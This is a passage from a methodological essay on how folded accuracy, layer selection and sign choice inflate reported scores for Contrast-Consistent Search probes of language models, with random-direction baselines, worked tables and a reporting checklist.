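The inflation is noticeable only near chance. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% has an average folded accuracy of 57.0% on 50 questions, but 55.0% on 400. At 75%, the effect is negligible even with 50 questions. Burns and colleagues used 400 test questions for nine of their datasets and 200 for the tenth. With that many questions, luck could have added at most about two points to their averages, and only if CCS had learned nothing on any dataset, so it can't explain an average of 71.2%.

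Choosing the sign afterwards makes the comparison with the model's calibrated answers slightly uneven. Those answers don't need a sign chosen for them, since "Yes" already means yes. If they were 45% accurate on some dataset, they would count as 45%, while a probe with the same accuracy would have its sign flipped and count as 55%.

Choosing the layer by test accuracy raises the chance level much further. With 32 uninformative layers whose errors are independent, the best folded accuracy averages about 66% on 50 questions and 56% on 400. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using the last layer. For models with both an encoder and a decoder, they used whichever generally had the lower CCS loss, which is computed without labels.

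The table compares the CCS figures in *Unsupervised Elicitation* with those for the paper's own method, internal coherence maximization, and with two chance levels. The chance levels assume that the CCS probes used the same test sets and models as the main experiments, with 32-layer models for mathematics and 80-layer models for the other two tasks.

| Task | CCS, % | Coherence method, % | Test items | Chance, one layer, % | Chance, best of all layers if independent, % |
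|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 2,971 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 1,000 | 51.3 | 54.2 |
| Better of two responses (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 933 | 51.3 | 54.4 |

Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so the real chance level lies between the last two columns. CCS is well above both on the first two tasks. On Alpaca, nine independent, uninformative layers would be enough to reach 53.0% by chance, so the result is no evidence that CCS found anything.

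Since both choices favoured CCS, its real disadvantage is probably at least as large as the table shows. The coherence method doesn't appear to need folding, because it searches for labels written as the words "True" and "False" and keeps those that the pretrained model can best predict from one another. The model already associates those words with truth and falsehood, so the sign comes from the model, much as it does when a researcher orients a probe with the model's answers. Starting the search from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, which suggests the starting labels don't set the sign. The comparison is weak evidence about the sign problem, though, because the coherence method also fine-tunes the model on the labels it finds.

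### Random directions as a baseline

A useless probe can score above 50% by luck, but also because a direction picked at random usually overlaps slightly with the truth direction. The overlap can be positive or negative, and choosing the sign afterwards counts both as gains.

A constructed example shows how large the gains can be. Suppose the differences between the halves of contrast pairs vary equally in D directions, with a standard deviation of 1, and truth shifts them by 2 or −2 along one of those directions. The best possible direction is then 97.7% accurate. A random direction picks up only about 1/√D of the shift, and its folded accuracy, however large the test set, averages roughly

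½ + (1/π) arctan(2/√D)

The formula gives about 65% when D is 16 and about 56% when D is 100. These figures are close to those in the forum study of compound statements, where random directions averaged 55% to 65% on two 70-billion-parameter models and logistic regression reached about 97%. With about 1,600 questions in each set, luck alone would give about 51%. The formula would also give about 51% if the models' activations varied equally across all 8,192 entries. The higher scores suggest that most of the variation lies in far fewer directions.

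*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes a simple way to get this baseline, which is to test CCS probes at their random starting weights, before any training. Roger did this with ten random seeds. The untrained probes were often surprisingly accurate, but trained CCS probes were still more accurate than lucky random probes would be expected to be.

He only used datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. In the constructed example, random directions are also more accurate when the truth signal is stronger. A baseline measured on easy datasets would therefore be too high for hard ones, so each dataset needs its own random baseline.

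The spread of the random scores matters as well as their average. On the "or" statements, CCS on Llama 3 scored 61.0%, while 12 random probes averaged 55.1% with a spread of 5.3 points. If that spread is a standard deviation and the scores follow a bell curve, about one random direction in eight would do at least as well as CCS. On single answers, where CCS scored 75.9% and random probes averaged 65.4%, about one in seventy would. Twelve probes are too few for precise estimates, but the difference between the two cases is large.

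Burns and colleagues did not test random probes, so it is hard to interpret their finding that CCS sometimes did well when trained on a single contrast pair. They trained it 32 times at each of several very small sample sizes and concluded that the direction may be relatively easy to find. If an untrained probe can reach 60% after folding, part of that success may have nothing to do with the training pair. They also used the prompt wording on which the model's own answers were most accurate, which requires labels to identify.

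Farquhar and colleagues include random probes as a baseline. They also report results from every random start, not only the one with the lowest loss, so readers can see when CCS finds different features on different runs.

### Transfer scores that cannot fall below half

Folding is most misleading when researchers test one probe on several datasets, because it hides sign flips between them. If a probe is 80% accurate on one dataset and 20% accurate on another, folding gives 80% on both, while using the same sign for both gives an average of 50%.

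For a probe with the same folded accuracy F on all m datasets, and the opposite sign on r of them, the average with one fixed sign is

F − (r/m)(2F − 1)

Burns and colleagues trained and tested CCS on every pair of datasets. Probes trained on Amazon reviews had an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%, slightly above the 71.2% that CCS reached without transfer. They describe folding as the rule for their evaluations and make no exception for the transfer tests. If the Amazon probe had been reversed on some of the ten datasets, the published average would still be 71.8%, but the average with a fixed sign would have been 63.1% with two reversals and 58.7% with three.

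The transfer results still support part of Burns and colleagues' argument. A raw accuracy of 28% on 400 questions is far from chance, so even a reversed probe would show that the two tasks share a direction. But they conclude that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task. That also requires the same end of the direction to mean "true" on every task, which folded scores can't test. The sign does reverse between some kinds of statement, such as affirmed and negated ones, so it could also reverse between tasks.

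Training one probe on all the datasets doesn't settle the sign either. Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 71.5% this way, and Roger also found little loss of accuracy compared with separate probes. But if the researcher reports the higher of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy on each dataset, the probe's single direction can still point the wrong way on some of them.

The same problem can arise within one dataset. Burns and colleagues used about nine prompt wordings per dataset and reported how much accuracy varied between them. They chose the sign that gave the higher accuracy on "a given test set" but didn't specify whether that meant one wording or all of them together. Suppose a probe is 70% accurate on five wordings and 40% accurate on the other four. Its average accuracy is 56.7% with one sign for all nine, but 65.6% if the researcher chooses the better sign for each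 wording separately.

Farquhar and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment with Alice's wrong answers about companies by setting the sign on the other topics alone. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on the other topics and 10% accurate on companies, with equal numbers of each. Folding the whole set gives 50%, which makes the probe look useless, while folding each half separately gives 90% twice, which makes it look reliable on both. Setting the sign on the other topics alone gives 90% and 10%, which shows that the probe reverses on companies.

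### What a sign chosen from labels costs

People who use a probe in practice have to choose its sign from limited information and will sometimes choose wrongly. With five labelled questions, a direction that is 75% accurate has a 10.4% risk of getting the wrong sign, which lowers its expected accuracy to 69.8%. The actual accuracy is 75% about nine times in ten and 25% the rest of the time, so reporting the 75% and the 10.4% separately is more informative than reporting only the 69.8% average.

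The loss can be large enough to change which method scores higher. If we treat the 71.2% average for CCS as its accuracy on a single dataset, choosing the sign with five labels gives a 14.8% risk of the wrong sign and an expected accuracy of 64.9%. This is below the 67.2% of the calibrated answers, which need no labels to choose a sign. With 11 labels, the expected accuracy is 68.4%, a lead of 1.2 points instead of four. With 27 labels, it is about 70.8%, and CCS keeps most of its lead.

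Weaker probes lose more accuracy when the sign has to be chosen from a few labels. CCS was 61.7% accurate on GPT-J, but its expected accuracy would be 54.9% if five labels were used to choose the sign. A folded score is therefore most misleading for weak probes, whose sign is also hardest to choose.

### A reporting checklist

Researchers can avoid most of these problems at little cost:

1. Fix the sign before scoring the test set, using questions that are not in it. If labels also help to choose the layer or the prompt wording, make those choices on separate questions too.
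2. State where the sign came from and how many labelled questions, anchor statements, compound pairs or model answers went into it. Give the estimated risk that it is wrong.
3. Use the same sign for every test set, topic and wording.
4. Report accuracy with that sign, or the AUROC without folding it, and leave values below 50% or 0.5 as they are.
5. Report folded accuracy as well if earlier work used it, next to the folded accuracy of random directions. The random directions should go through the same choice of layer as the probe.
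6. Count the test sets on which the probe falls clearly below chance.

The table shows a constructed report for a probe whose sign comes from 27 labelled film reviews. Each test set has 400 questions.

| Test set | Accuracy with the fixed sign, % | Folded accuracy, % | Random directions, folded, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88 | 88 | 64 |
| News topics | 74 | 74 | 60 |
| Everyday reasoning | 58 | 58 | 56 |
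| Negated facts | 27 | 73 | 59 |
| Mean | 61.8 | 73.3 | 59.8 |

The right baseline is 50% for the fixed-sign mean of 61.8% and 59.8% for the folded mean of 73.3%. Comparing the folded mean with 50% would exaggerate the probe's advantage. The probe is reversed on one of the four test sets, which the folded column does not show. On everyday reasoning, the probe is barely better than a random direction.

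With 400 questions, the standard deviation of the accuracy is at most 2.5 points, so a score below 45% is good evidence of a reversal. A score between 45% and 55% could mean that the probe doesn't work on that test set or that it works very weakly with either sign.

Reporting the CCS loss on the test questions also helps. The loss needs no labels and, in its symmetric form, doesn't depend on the sign. Roger found that the original loss was sometimes above 0.20 on test data, which is worse than the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. The probes had overfitted their training data and often rated both halves of a pair as true or both as false. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because their answers were still fairly accurate.

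The first public CCS repository left the sigmoid out of its linear probe and did not normalise the variance by default, according to an anonymous list, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*. A researcher who reproduces CCS from that repository may get different scores for reasons unrelated to the sign.

Many older results give only folded accuracies, but readers can still compare them with chance. On 400 balanced questions, a useless probe has a folded accuracy above 56.4% only about 1% of the time. If the researchers also chose the best of 32 layers, a cut-off of about 59% keeps the chance of a useless probe passing to 1%. Unbalanced answers raise these figures, because a probe that gives the same answer to every question has a folded accuracy equal to the share of the more common answer.
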